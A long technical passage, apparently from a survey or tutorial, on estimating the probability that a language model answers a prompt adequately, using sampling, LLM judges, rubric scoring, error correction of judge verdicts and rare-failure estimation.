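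The third option is to describe the criterion to a language model and ask for a verdict. Ilia and Aziz used three models from the company Mistral, with 7, 12 and 22 billion parameters. The prompts differed in three main ways:

- In the one-step version, the judge received the passage, the question and the response, and had to output only "True" or "False". The prompt asked either whether the passage supported the answer or whether the answer was plausible given the passage.
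- In the two-step version, the 7B model first rewrote the question and response as a statement. The judge then decided whether the passage supported the statement or, in another variant, whether it failed to contradict it. One variant also included a worked example.
- In the reasoning version, the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict on plausibility.

They also asked language models to play the part of an entailment model, with either two or three possible labels.

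For PROBAR, a program turned the judge's text into a verdict by searching for the words "true" and "false", ignoring capitalization. If it found exactly one of them, that was the verdict. If it found both or neither, it discarded the response and computed PROBAR from the rest. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, likewise skips any score that its program can't parse.

Discarding responses with unreadable verdicts is harmless only if those responses resemble the others. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found that 79% to 89% of the answers that language-model graders marked "cannot judge" were correct. An unreadable verdict isn't quite the same as an undecided one, but if it follows a similar pattern, discarding makes the score too low. Suppose eight of ten responses are good, and the judge accepts six of these, rejects the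 two bad ones and gives no readable verdict on the other two. The score is then 6/8 = 0.75 instead of 0.8. Asking the judge again, or asking a second judge, is safer than discarding, and the number of lost verdicts should be reported either way.

### The comparison on fifty prompts

To choose among these judges, Ilia and Aziz labelled responses to 50 ambiguous questions from Abg-COQA. They sampled ten responses per question from each of four OPT models, for a total of 500 per model. OPT is an older model family from Meta, and the four models have 2.7 to 30 billion parameters.

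They report rates, from which one can work out the underlying counts. For the smallest OPT model, 181 of the 500 responses were adequate. The 12B Mistral model with the one-step "plausible" prompt accepted 136 of these and wrongly accepted 69 of the 319 inadequate ones. Four statistics summarise such a result:

- Recall is the share of adequate responses that the judge accepts: 136/181 = 0.75.
- The false-positive rate is the share of inadequate responses that it accepts: 69/319 = 0.22.
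- Precision is the share of accepted responses that are adequate: 136/205 = 0.66.
- F1 combines precision and recall as $2PR/(P+R)$, which gives 0.70.

Ilia and Aziz compared the judges by F1. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the four OPT models. The first row, added here for comparison, gives the F1 a judge would get by accepting every response.

| Judge | Criterion and method | F1 |
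|---|---|---|
| Accept every response | None | 0.53–0.69 |
| RoBERTa | Entailment | 0.29–0.35 |
| DeBERTa | Entailment | 0.43–0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | Supported, one step | 0.71–0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | Plausible, one step | 0.53–0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | Supported, two steps | 0.63–0.69 |
| Mistral 7B | Not contradicted, two steps | 0.61–0.69 |
| Mistral 12B | Supported, one step | 0.68–0.76 |
| Mistral 12B | Plausible, one step | 0.70–0.78 |
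| Mistral 12B | Plausible, reasoning first | 0.52–0.65 |
| Mistral 22B | Plausible, one step | 0.68–0.75 |

The 7B model with "supported" was best for two of the OPT models, and the 12B model with "plausible" was best for the other two. Ilia and Aziz used the 12B model with "plausible" in their main experiments on Abg-COQA.

The best wording depended on the judge, so a prompt that works with one judge needs to be tested again with another. On the smallest OPT model's responses, changing "supported" to "plausible" lowered the 7B judge's F1 from 0.72 to 0.56 but raised the 12B judge's from 0.68 to 0.70. Larger judges weren't reliably better, since the 22B model never came first. Rewriting the answer as a statement lowered the 7B judge's score by 6 to 9 points. The rewriting can also go wrong, and it doesn't preserve clarifying questions.

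The judge did surprisingly badly when it reasoned before giving its verdict. The verdicts themselves must have been worse, because the published rates imply that the parsing rule lost only 11 to 13 of each 500, even though a judge that reasons aloud is likely to write both "true" and "false".

F1 is a poor guide to which judge will give the best adequacy scores. DeBERTa has a lower F1 than a judge that accepts every response, but that judge would be useless because it would give every prompt a score of 1. DeBERTa distinguishes the responses somewhat, accepting about a third of the adequate ones and 8% of the inadequate ones. F1 doesn't count correct rejections, and it rises when more of the responses are adequate. As the share of adequate responses rose from 36% for the smallest OPT model to 53% for the largest, the chosen judge's F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.78, even though its false-positive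 rate also rose, from 22% to 28%. Recall and the false-positive rate are more informative, and both are needed to correct the score for classifier errors.

Precision has the same weakness, as the next-word classifier shows. Ilia and Aziz labelled 50 words that OPT models had produced from the original texts and 50 that the models had produced after seeing a random text instead, judging both sets against the originals. The classifier's precision was 0.94 on the first set and 0.56 on the second. But it was bad at spotting implausible words in both sets, accepting all three in the first and 20 of the 25 in the second. Its precision was high on the first set only because that set contained so few implausible words.

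Ilia and Aziz did the labelling themselves, with one annotator per item, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. They chose the best of 15 combinations of judge and prompt using the same 50 questions they report results on, which slightly inflates the winner's score. They never checked the AmbigQA classifier against human labels. Their only evidence that it works is PROBAR's good AUROC there, which depends only on the order of the scores.

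### How later judges perform

The Mistral judges date from 2024, and newer models often agree with people much better. Hisada and colleagues tested nine configurations of recent models on 997 verdicts that physicians had settled jointly. The best, Qwen3.8-27B, had a balanced F1 of 0.851, and the worst had 0.795. Individual physicians scored 0.756 when compared with one another. This doesn't show that the models are better than physicians, because the models were compared with the settled verdicts, while the physicians were compared with each other before they had resolved their disagreements.

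Reasoning still didn't help in that study, but it did little harm. Qwen scored 0.851 without it and 0.820 to 0.825 with it, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5 the difference was 0.004. The large loss with Mistral 12B may therefore be due more to that model than to reasoning in general.

A judge can agree almost completely with humans on short factual answers. The judge in *Why Don't You Know?* matched a human annotator on 98% to 100% of answers, depending on question type. But high overall agreement can hide errors that fall mostly in one direction. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The published table implies that the judge accepted 3% of the wrong answers but rejected 15% of the right ones, often because they were accurate but underspecified.

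The most worrying result for PROBAR comes from *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a collection of riddles from many communities. Individual judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.8. But they rejected 25% to 29% of the answers people had marked as different but valid, compared with about 5% of plainly correct answers. PROBAR was designed to credit different but valid answers, so a judge with this bias would lower the scores of open-ended prompts in particular.

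### Judging without reference answers

Most of these studies gave the judge a reference answer, which an adequacy classifier doesn't have, so its errors may go in a different direction. Feng and colleagues found that three judges given only reference answers were too strict. On average, they withheld 16% to 20% of the credit due to correct answers but gave wrong answers only 3% to 7%. Reference lists are often incomplete, and the judges marked down correct answers that were missing from them. Feng and colleagues also cite Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), who found that judges without references tend to give wrong answers too much credit. This mistake is more dangerous in an adequacy classifier, because a model that is confidently wrong then gets a high score.

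Retrieved evidence might help the classifier. Feng and colleagues propose a grader in which a language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches and condenses the results into a short note. The searches are based only on the question, so the answer can't influence which evidence the judge sees. Removing the note raised the credit withheld from correct answers from 8.2% to 11.5%. The grader also had reference answers, so these figures don't show how much a note would help a classifier that has none. But the method suits PROBAR because one note can be used for all the responses sampled for a prompt.

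### Preference for a model's own family

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists known biases of language-model judges, including preferences for longer responses, responses in a particular position, and the judge's own output. Position bias does not affect PROBAR because its judge sees one response at a time. Self-preference is a danger, especially since it is tempting to let a model grade its own samples.

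A judge model's bias toward its own responses is hard to measure because those responses may actually be better. To address this, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. Among outputs that failed a criterion, they divided the judge's false-positive rate on its own outputs by its average rate on those of unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and an average of 4% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5.

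On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the ratio for GPT-5 was about 20. GPT-5's verdicts there were 97% correct, so its small number of errors on other models' code probably contributes to the high ratio. Its own failures might also have been harder to detect than those of weaker models. But when Pombal and colleagues compared problems of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. For many other judges, it was close to 1.

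The bias also varies between model families. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models from their own families, but that Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Ilia and Aziz therefore ran little risk of this bias by using Mistral models to judge OPT responses.

Hiding the generating model's name does little to reduce a judge's bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, it removed only about 8% of the bias. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five families worked better, though some bias remained. The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a different family than the generating model, which also reduces the risk that the two share a false belief.

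### Long responses and rubrics

PROBAR's published tests used short responses. A single question about plausibility is too crude for judging a page of medical advice, which can be accurate in one paragraph and dangerous in the next. A rubric divides the judgement into smaller questions.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known example. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports an average of 11.4 criteria per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Each has a nonzero weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for things a response should avoid. A language model decides separately whether the response meets each criterion.

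Let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$, and let $m_j$ be 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. The response's score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}.$$

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) notes that a single conversation's score can be negative. Only the average over all conversations has to be between 0 and 1.

Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 9 points for advising them to call an ambulance, 6 for advising them not to drive, 5 for asking about other symptoms, and −8 for advising them to wait until morning. The positive weights add up to 20. A response that meets only the first two criteria scores 15/20 = 0.75, while a muddled response that meets all four scores 12/20 = 0.60.

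PROBAR needs a yes or no. The obvious rule is to accept a response if its score reaches a threshold, but a threshold of 0.5 would accept the muddled response along with its dangerous advice. A better rule adds a veto: the score must reach the threshold, and the response must not meet any criterion with a severe negative weight. To set the threshold, one can have people label whole responses as adequate or inadequate and choose the value that best reproduces their verdicts. (Averaging the scores without a threshold is also possible, but the result is an expected score and no longer a probability.)

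When a threshold defines adequacy, grading errors can change whether a response with a score near it counts as adequate. Even the best grader that Hisada and colleagues tested differed from the physicians' score by 0.144 on average, so a response with a true score of 0.55 could easily be graded below a threshold of 0.5. Errors in the rubric can have the same effect. They graded one response from Claude Opus 5.5 about chest pain with a rubric written for Brazil and only translated into Japanese, and again with one adapted to Japan. It scored 0.51 and then 0.84, partly because the translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. With a threshold of 0.6, the response would have been adequate only under the adapted rubric. They also found mistakes in the original HealthBench rubrics, one of which both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication.

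The larger obstacle is that a new user's prompt has no physician-written rubric. One could use a general rubric for a whole class of prompts or have a language model derive the criteria. *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (2026) takes the second approach when a source document is available. Its prompt tells the judge to extract the claims needed to answer the question, then return "incorrect" if the answer gets one wrong, "partial" if one is missing and "complete" if all are present. Accepting only "complete" gives a strict criterion, which can be made more lenient by also accepting "partial". Without a source document, the quality of the derived criteria is limited by the knowledge of the model that writes them.

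### Validating the classifier

A classifier that worked in a published study may fail on other prompts or models, so it needs to be tested on the ones it will be used for. The following procedure draws on the studies above.

1. Write down the criterion, including the treatment of refusals, partial answers and hedges. Give the same text to the annotators and, as far as possible, to the judge.
2. Draw prompts at random from those that real users send, or from the closest available substitute. Include both ambiguous and unambiguous ones. Sample the responses with the settings the product will use.
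3. Have two people label each response without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third settle disagreements. Feng and colleagues did this for 400 answers, with annotators who looked up the facts themselves, and recorded the judges' scores before the labelling began.
4. Choose the judge and its prompt on one part of the labelled prompts. Report recall and the false-positive rate on the rest.

The third step assumes a right verdict exists, but people may disagree for good reasons on open-ended prompts. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that forcing such disagreements into a single label can lead to choosing a judge that performs up to 34% worse than the best alternative. It is therefore worth keeping the individual labels and checking whether the judge's verdicts also split on the responses people disagree about.

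Published studies differ greatly in how many labels they use. *Why Don't You Know?* checked 50 responses per model and type of question, *AMA-Bench* (2026) checked 300 in total, and *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used 1,994 with three annotators each. The number needed depends on the precision required. For a rate $r$ estimated from $n$ independent labels, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}.$$

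An estimated false-positive rate of 0.2 has a margin of error of 0.08 with 100 labelled inadequate responses and 0.05 with 250. If 80% of a model's responses are adequate, finding 100 inadequate ones takes about 500 labels. One can save work by labelling a larger share of the responses on which two judges disagree, provided one then weights each label by the inverse of its chance of selection, as Feng and colleagues did.

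Responses to the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together, so their labels are less informative than labels for responses to different prompts. With $m$ responses per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between their labels, $n$ labels are equivalent to about $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.3, then 500 labels are equivalent to about 135 independent labels when they come from 50 prompts, and about 385 when they come from 250. A reasonable target for each generating model is two responses to each of 250 prompts.

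The judge needs a separate test for each generating model because its error rates can change with the model. The chosen Mistral judge had a false-positive rate of 20% on one OPT model and 28% on another from the same family. Family preference can make the differences larger. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that judges can also be uneven within a single evaluation set, so it helps to compute the rates separately for the main types of prompt where there are enough labels. A second judge from another family is an easy additional check, but agreement between the two is weak evidence that they are right, because the judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two thirds of their errors. Any change to the generating model, the judge or the judge's prompt requires repeating the test.

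## Sampling responses and computing the estimate

PROBAR is the share of sampled responses classified as adequate, so its value depends on how one samples and how many responses one draws. The classifier's mistakes also affect the value, but one can correct for some of them.

### The choice of sampler

As Herbold and Lemmerich put it, changing the temperature effectively means using a different language model. At temperature $T$, each next-token probability $p_i$ becomes

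$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in order from most to least likely until their total probability reaches a chosen value. Both then scale up the kept tokens' probabilities so that they sum to 1.

Suppose a model names the capital of Scotland in a single token, and its three candidate cities have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The adequacy probability depends on which of them is Edinburgh:

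| Sampler | Edinburgh is likeliest | Edinburgh is second likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Top-k of 2, or top-p of 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Top-k of 1 (greedy) | 1 | 0 |

Halving the temperature raises the score if the model's most probable answer is right and lowers it if that answer is wrong. If the product runs at temperature 0.5, a score computed at temperature 1 is therefore too low for some prompts and too high for others, so no single adjustment can correct the scores for all prompts.

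The safest rule is to sample exactly as the deployed system does and to count whatever reaches the user as the response. If the product filters a draft and tries again, one draw is the final text. Length limits and stopping rules also affect the estimate. Ilia and Aziz cut responses off at 150 tokens, and on Abg-COQA they also ended each response at its first full stop, so their Abg-COQA scores describe very short answers. They used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1, which leave the network's probabilities unadjusted. They list no top-k value, and software often has its own default, so anyone repeating the experiment should set one explicitly.

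Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to use sampling settings other than the deployed ones. Someone comparing two networks might run both at temperature 1 even if neither product does. If the product uses greedy decoding, sampling as deployed gives the same response every time, so the score can only be 0 or 1. Getting a score between those values requires a higher temperature, and that score describes the product only indirectly. In either case, the settings should appear next to the score.

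### What stays fixed

Herbold and Lemmerich ask analysts to state which parts of the process they hold fixed and which they vary. PROBAR normally varies only the response and holds fixed the wording of the prompt, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), any earlier conversation, the model version and the judge. The score therefore doesn't measure any unreliability that comes from changing these fixed parts.

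Wording probably matters most, and its effect can be very large when failures are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary rewrites of a query, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. To include this variation, one can draw a new wording at random for each sample. The result estimates the average probability of an adequate response across wordings, which is closer to what a user who phrases things differently will experience, but it no longer describes any one prompt.

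Each draw also needs a fresh session. If ten answers come from the same conversation, the earlier answers become part of the prompt for the later ones, so the draws are no longer independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, similarly assume that whole tasks are independent and warn that this assumption fails for agents with memory.

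In a wider sense that comes from software engineering, "reliability" is the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure, under a stated distribution of tasks. The probability of an adequate response to each prompt, $p(x)$, is one input to this calculation. Suppose 70% of a product's uses are a prompt with $p(x) = 0.99$ and 30% are one with $p(x) = 0.8$. A random use then succeeds with probability 0.933, and ten independent uses all succeed with probability $0.933^{10}$, or about 50%, so about half of users would see a failure within ten uses even though both prompts score fairly well.

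### How much a few samples reveal

The Wilson interval is a standard confidence interval for a proportion. For an estimate $\hat{p}$ from $N$ samples, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The simpler margin of error used earlier for the classifier's rates works badly with few samples. For 8 adequate responses out of 10, it puts the upper end at 1.05, which is impossible, and for 10 out of 10 the interval has no width at all.

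A score of 0.8 has these Wilson intervals:

| Adequate responses | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.38 to 0.96 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 0.77 to 0.82 |

With ten samples, a score of 0.8 is consistent with a model that fails on the prompt half the time. Making the confidence interval ten times narrower takes roughly a hundred times as many samples.

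Perfect scores are easy to overrate. If a response fails with probability $q$, ten samples contain no failure with probability $(1-q)^{10}$. This falls to 5% at $q = 0.26$. So after ten adequate responses out of ten, the 95% one-sided upper bound on the failure rate is still 26%. To bound the rate below $q$, one needs

$$N \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

samples without a single failure. That is 299 samples for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. (A handy approximation is $3/q$.)

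A prompt with a true failure rate of 0.5% is within the 1% bound but will usually fail such a test, because 299 samples are free of failures only 22% of the time. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 samples for the same bound. One has to choose the plan in advance, because drawing more samples whenever the result is disappointing would invalidate the bound.

### Ranking needs fewer samples than certifying

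A handful of samples per prompt can be enough for selective prediction, which only needs scores that tend to be higher for prompts the model answers more reliably. Certifying each prompt, which could take three hundred samples, may be impractical for a live service, but selective prediction doesn't require it.

Ilia and Aziz tested smaller sample sizes on the 50 Abg-COQA questions they had labelled by hand. They drew subsets of the ten responses to each question, recomputed PROBAR, and averaged the AUROC over five repetitions. AUROC rose with the number of samples, but with five or more it was reasonably close to the result with ten. The experiment was small, and the subsets came from the same ten responses they were compared with, so it is better evidence for diminishing returns than for a cutoff of five.

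Five responses per prompt can usually distinguish a good prompt from a bad one, but not from one that is only slightly worse. If two prompts have adequacy probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the better prompt scores higher 97% of the time, and most of the remaining cases are ties. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, the better prompt scores higher only 50% of the time, with 27% ties and 23% reversals.

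If the adequacy probabilities of a set of prompts were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation between the estimate and the true value would be $\sqrt{N/(N+2)}$, which is 0.85 for five samples per prompt, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. The correlations would be much lower if most prompts had probabilities between 0.8 and 1, as they might with a strong model. A sample size that worked for OPT models in 2024 may therefore be too small for a better model.

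Using few samples also makes the estimate coarse. Five responses allow only six scores, so many prompts tie, and a threshold of 0.9 has the same effect as a threshold of 1.

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

All of this treats the judge's verdicts as correct. If they aren't, more samples lead to a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

If $r$ is the judge's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of all responses that it accepts is

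$$\text{observed} = r\,p + f\,(1-p),$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{\text{observed} - f}{r - f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for benchmark scores from language-model judges.

Ilia and Aziz don't correct their scores, but we can calculate both rates from the counts they publish. For OPT-30B, their chosen judge accepted 212 of 266 adequate responses and 66 of 234 inadequate ones, which gives $r = 0.80$ and $f = 0.28$. If these rates held on every prompt, a prompt whose responses were all adequate would score about 0.80, and one whose responses were all inadequate would score about 0.28. Scores would therefore span little more than half of the scale from 0 to 1. Correction changes a raw score of 0.5 to 0.42 and 0.7 to 0.81. It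 raises 0.8 to very slightly above 1, which we cap at 1. The raw score is too high for prompts with an adequacy probability below 0.58 and too low for those above it.

For OPT-2.7B, the rates are 0.75 and 0.22. They differ only slightly from OPT-30B's rates, but enough to distort the correction if OPT-30B's rates are used instead. The judge accepted 41% of OPT-2.7B's responses, while 36% were adequate. Correcting the 41% with OPT-30B's rates gives 25%, which is further from the true 36% than the uncorrected figure.

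*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies the mistake of measuring the judge's rates once and reusing them for every model. Any mismatch in the rates leads to an error proportional to $1/(r-f)$, so a small mismatch matters more when the judge is weaker. Lee and colleagues had shown that the correction can remain valid when the test questions change, if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the response is right, but that result doesn't justify reusing the rates for every model.

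He tried this on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, with answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, $r - f$ for mathematics was 0.40 on Gemma's answers and 0.52 on Qwen's. For biology, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, with a confidence interval that included zero. When $r - f$ is near zero, the judge accepts right and wrong answers about equally often, and dividing by $r - f$ is meaningless. In biology, reusing one model's rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

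This is another reason to test the judge on each model's responses, and to check $r - f$ before correcting anything.

### What the correction costs

Dividing by $r - f$ also magnifies the sampling error. With OPT-30B's rates, every margin of error nearly doubles. If the judge accepts 50 of 100 responses, the raw interval runs from 0.40 to 0.60, and the corrected one from 0.24 to 0.61.

The rates themselves are uncertain as well. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance that includes both sources of error. If $o$ is the observed share, and the rates come from $m_1$ labelled adequate responses and $m_0$ labelled inadequate ones, the variance is

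$$\frac{1}{(r-f)^2}\left[\frac{o(1-o)}{N} + p^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{m_1} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}\right].$$

For a prompt with $p = 0.5$ and the OPT-30B figures, the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 with ten responses and 0.2 with a hundred. Drawing more responses can't reduce it below 0.07, because the last two terms don't depend on $N$. This minimum is too low, since the 500 labels came from only 50 prompts. If those labels are equivalent to 135 independent ones, as in the previous section's example, the minimum is 0.14.

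The last two terms also show how to divide the labelling effort between adequate and inadequate responses. When $p$ is high, the error in $r$ matters most, so one needs more labelled adequate responses, while a low $p$ calls for more inadequate ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, for example ten labels of each kind, and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

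With few samples, correcting the score can increase its error. For a prompt with $p = 0.8$, if the OPT-30B rates are known exactly, the raw score from ten samples has a root-mean-square error of 0.18, while the corrected score, cut off at 0 and 1, has an error of 0.24. With a hundred samples, the raw score's error is 0.12 and the corrected score's is less than 0.09. So with ten samples per prompt, the correction is worth making only to remove the bias from an average over many prompts.

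Ranking prompts doesn't require the correction if the judge's rates are the same for all of them, because the formula is linear with a positive slope and so preserves their order. AUROC can then change only through ties at 0 and 1. The correction matters for reading the score as a probability, or for comparing prompts or models on which the judge has different rates.

### Errors that repeat within a prompt

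A more basic problem is that the correction assumes the judge's mistakes are independent across responses, which is often false when the responses are to the same prompt.

Suppose the judge misreads the earlier library question about the colour of the mother's book as a question about the girl's brown chair. If the model answers "Brown" nine times out of ten, the judge will accept all nine. If it also rejects the one response that says "Red", the score is 0.9, while the true value is 0.1. Drawing a thousand responses would only make the wrong score look more certain, because the same misreading affects how the judge grades every response.

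Overall rates can't reveal this. A false-positive rate of 0.28 could mean that the judge wrongly accepts about 28% of the bad responses to every prompt. It could also mean that it accepts every bad response to 28% of the prompts and none to the others. In the second case, hopeless prompts score either 0 or 1, and the correction, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, leaves those scores unchanged. The correction still gives the right average over many prompts, which is what Lee and colleagues and Fiedler use it for, but it doesn't give the right answer for individual prompts.

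Suppose half of all prompts are perfect and half are hopeless, and the judge accepts ten responses out of ten. If its errors are independent, the odds that the prompt is perfect are $(0.797/0.282)^{10}$, or about 32,000 to 1. If the judge makes the same mistake on every response to a prompt, the odds are 0.797/0.282, or less than 3 to 1, however many responses are sampled.

Real judges are probably somewhere in between. The earlier formula for correlated labels also applies to their errors. If errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, ten verdicts are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones and a hundred to 3.3, and adding more never raises the equivalent above 3.4. Ilia and Aziz's speculation that more samples make PROBAR more robust to the classifier's mistakes therefore holds for the random part of those mistakes but not for the part that repeats.

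Since more samples don't help, one needs different evidence. A second judge from another model family may read the question correctly. Repeating the same judge only averages out its own randomness. For a prompt that is important enough, a person can label some of the responses. Fiedler found that a method called PPI++, short for prediction-powered inference, tolerates weak judges better than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Its estimate is

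$$\text{human share} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's share on the rest} - \text{judge's share on the labelled ones}),$$

where one chooses $\lambda$ to reduce the variance. Suppose a person finds 14 of 20 randomly chosen responses adequate, while the judge accepts 10 of those 20 and 60% of another 180. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 0.7 + (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.8. Because the labels come from the same prompt, a consistent misreading affects both of the judge's shares and largely cancels out. This is far too slow for live questions, but it is practical for a fixed prompt that a company sends a million times.

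### Rare failures

A prompt with a one-in-a-million failure rate still fails once a day on average if it runs a million times a day. Plain sampling can't measure such a low rate. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) explains that when the probability of failure is well below $1/N$, a sample of $N$ responses almost always contains no failures, so the estimate is zero whether the probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

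Angell and colleagues show how much a small sample can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models and judged the responses with a classifier. With one greedy response per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the shares were 0.3% and 17.9%. The exact figures depend heavily on the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, the share would be about 63% even if every response were harmless. False alarms were probably much rarer than that, at least on Olmo's responses, since its share was only 17.9%.

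The same difficulty arises whenever an imperfect judge is used to certify a low failure rate. Suppose one response in 1,000 is inadequate, and the judge rejects it along with 1% of the adequate ones. About 91% of its rejections are then mistakes. A person can review the few rejections, but this review misses any failures that the judge accepts. With $f = 0.28$ and independent errors, bounding the failure rate below 1% takes 416 samples without a confirmed failure, instead of 299.

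Importance sampling reaches rarer events by sampling from a different model in which failures are common, then weighting each response to undo the change. If $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability of a response under the substitute model, the estimate of the failure probability is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{p(y_n \mid x)}{q(y_n \mid x)}\,\mathbf{1}[y_n \text{ is a failure}].$$

Suppose half of the substitute's responses are failures, and each failure is 5,000 times more likely under the substitute than under the original model. Then 500 samples from the substitute will include about 250 failures, each with a weight of 1/5,000, so the estimated probability of failure is 250/(5,000 × 500) = 0.0001. Sampling from the original model would take about 10,000 responses, on average, to produce one failure.

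Angell and colleagues build the substitute by activation steering. They compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference to that activity as the model generates text. To keep the weights from varying too much, they can mix the steered model's probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but took 10 to 20 times fewer responses. This method is the most relevant to the adequacy probability because it estimates a failure rate for one fixed prompt. It requires access to the model's internal activity and token probabilities, which rules out most commercial services. It can also miss a kind of failure that the substitute rarely produces.

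Most other work on rare outputs concerns random prompts instead. Wu and Hilton estimate how often a random prompt makes a small model produce a particular token. They decode greedily, so the prompt determines the output. Importance sampling worked best in their tests, but it needs to sample some prompts that trigger the token. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that for the rarest tokens it often samples none and gives an estimate of zero.

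Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of cases pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on, then six stages reach a probability of one in a million, and each stage is easy to estimate. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to models they can only query, with as few as 200 evaluations. But they measure excessively long or repetitive output, which has a natural scale. A yes-or-no adequacy verdict has no intermediate levels, so splitting would need something like a rubric score. They also acknowledge that their probabilities don't estimate how often failures occur in deployment, because their distribution of prompts is artificial.

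In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the most failure-prone prompts in a test set to predict the highest failure probability among a larger number of prompts. They first estimate, for each test prompt, the probability that a sampled response shows some unwanted behaviour. This is $1 - p(x)$ if the behaviour is giving an inadequate response. In the extreme tail, they expect the negative logarithm of the highest failure probability to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in prompts. For example, if it is 8 for the worst prompt in 100 and 4 for the worst in 1,000, it should be 2 for the worst in 10,000. These values correspond to failure probabilities of 0.03%, 1.8% and 13.5%.

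They fit this relationship to the ten most failure-prone prompts in the test set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. Most of these experiments measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, which they could compute without sampling, so the results don't include the noise of estimating each prompt's failure rate from samples and a judge. The method also relies on future prompts resembling the test prompts, and because it fits only ten points, its forecast can vary considerably between test sets. Even a good forecast of how bad the worst prompt is likely to be doesn't identify that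 prompt.

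## Predicting the score without sampling

Estimating an adequacy probability from $N$ samples takes $N$ generations and $N$ judgements for every prompt. A service that receives 100,000 prompts a day and samples ten responses to each would need a million extra generations and a million judgements a day. A trained predictor estimates the score from the prompt alone, in one pass, before the model has written anything. It needs sampled and judged responses to learn from, but ten responses to each of 5,000 training prompts cost only as much as sampling 5% of one day's traffic. (That cost recurs whenever the model, the sampling settings or the adequacy criterion changes.)

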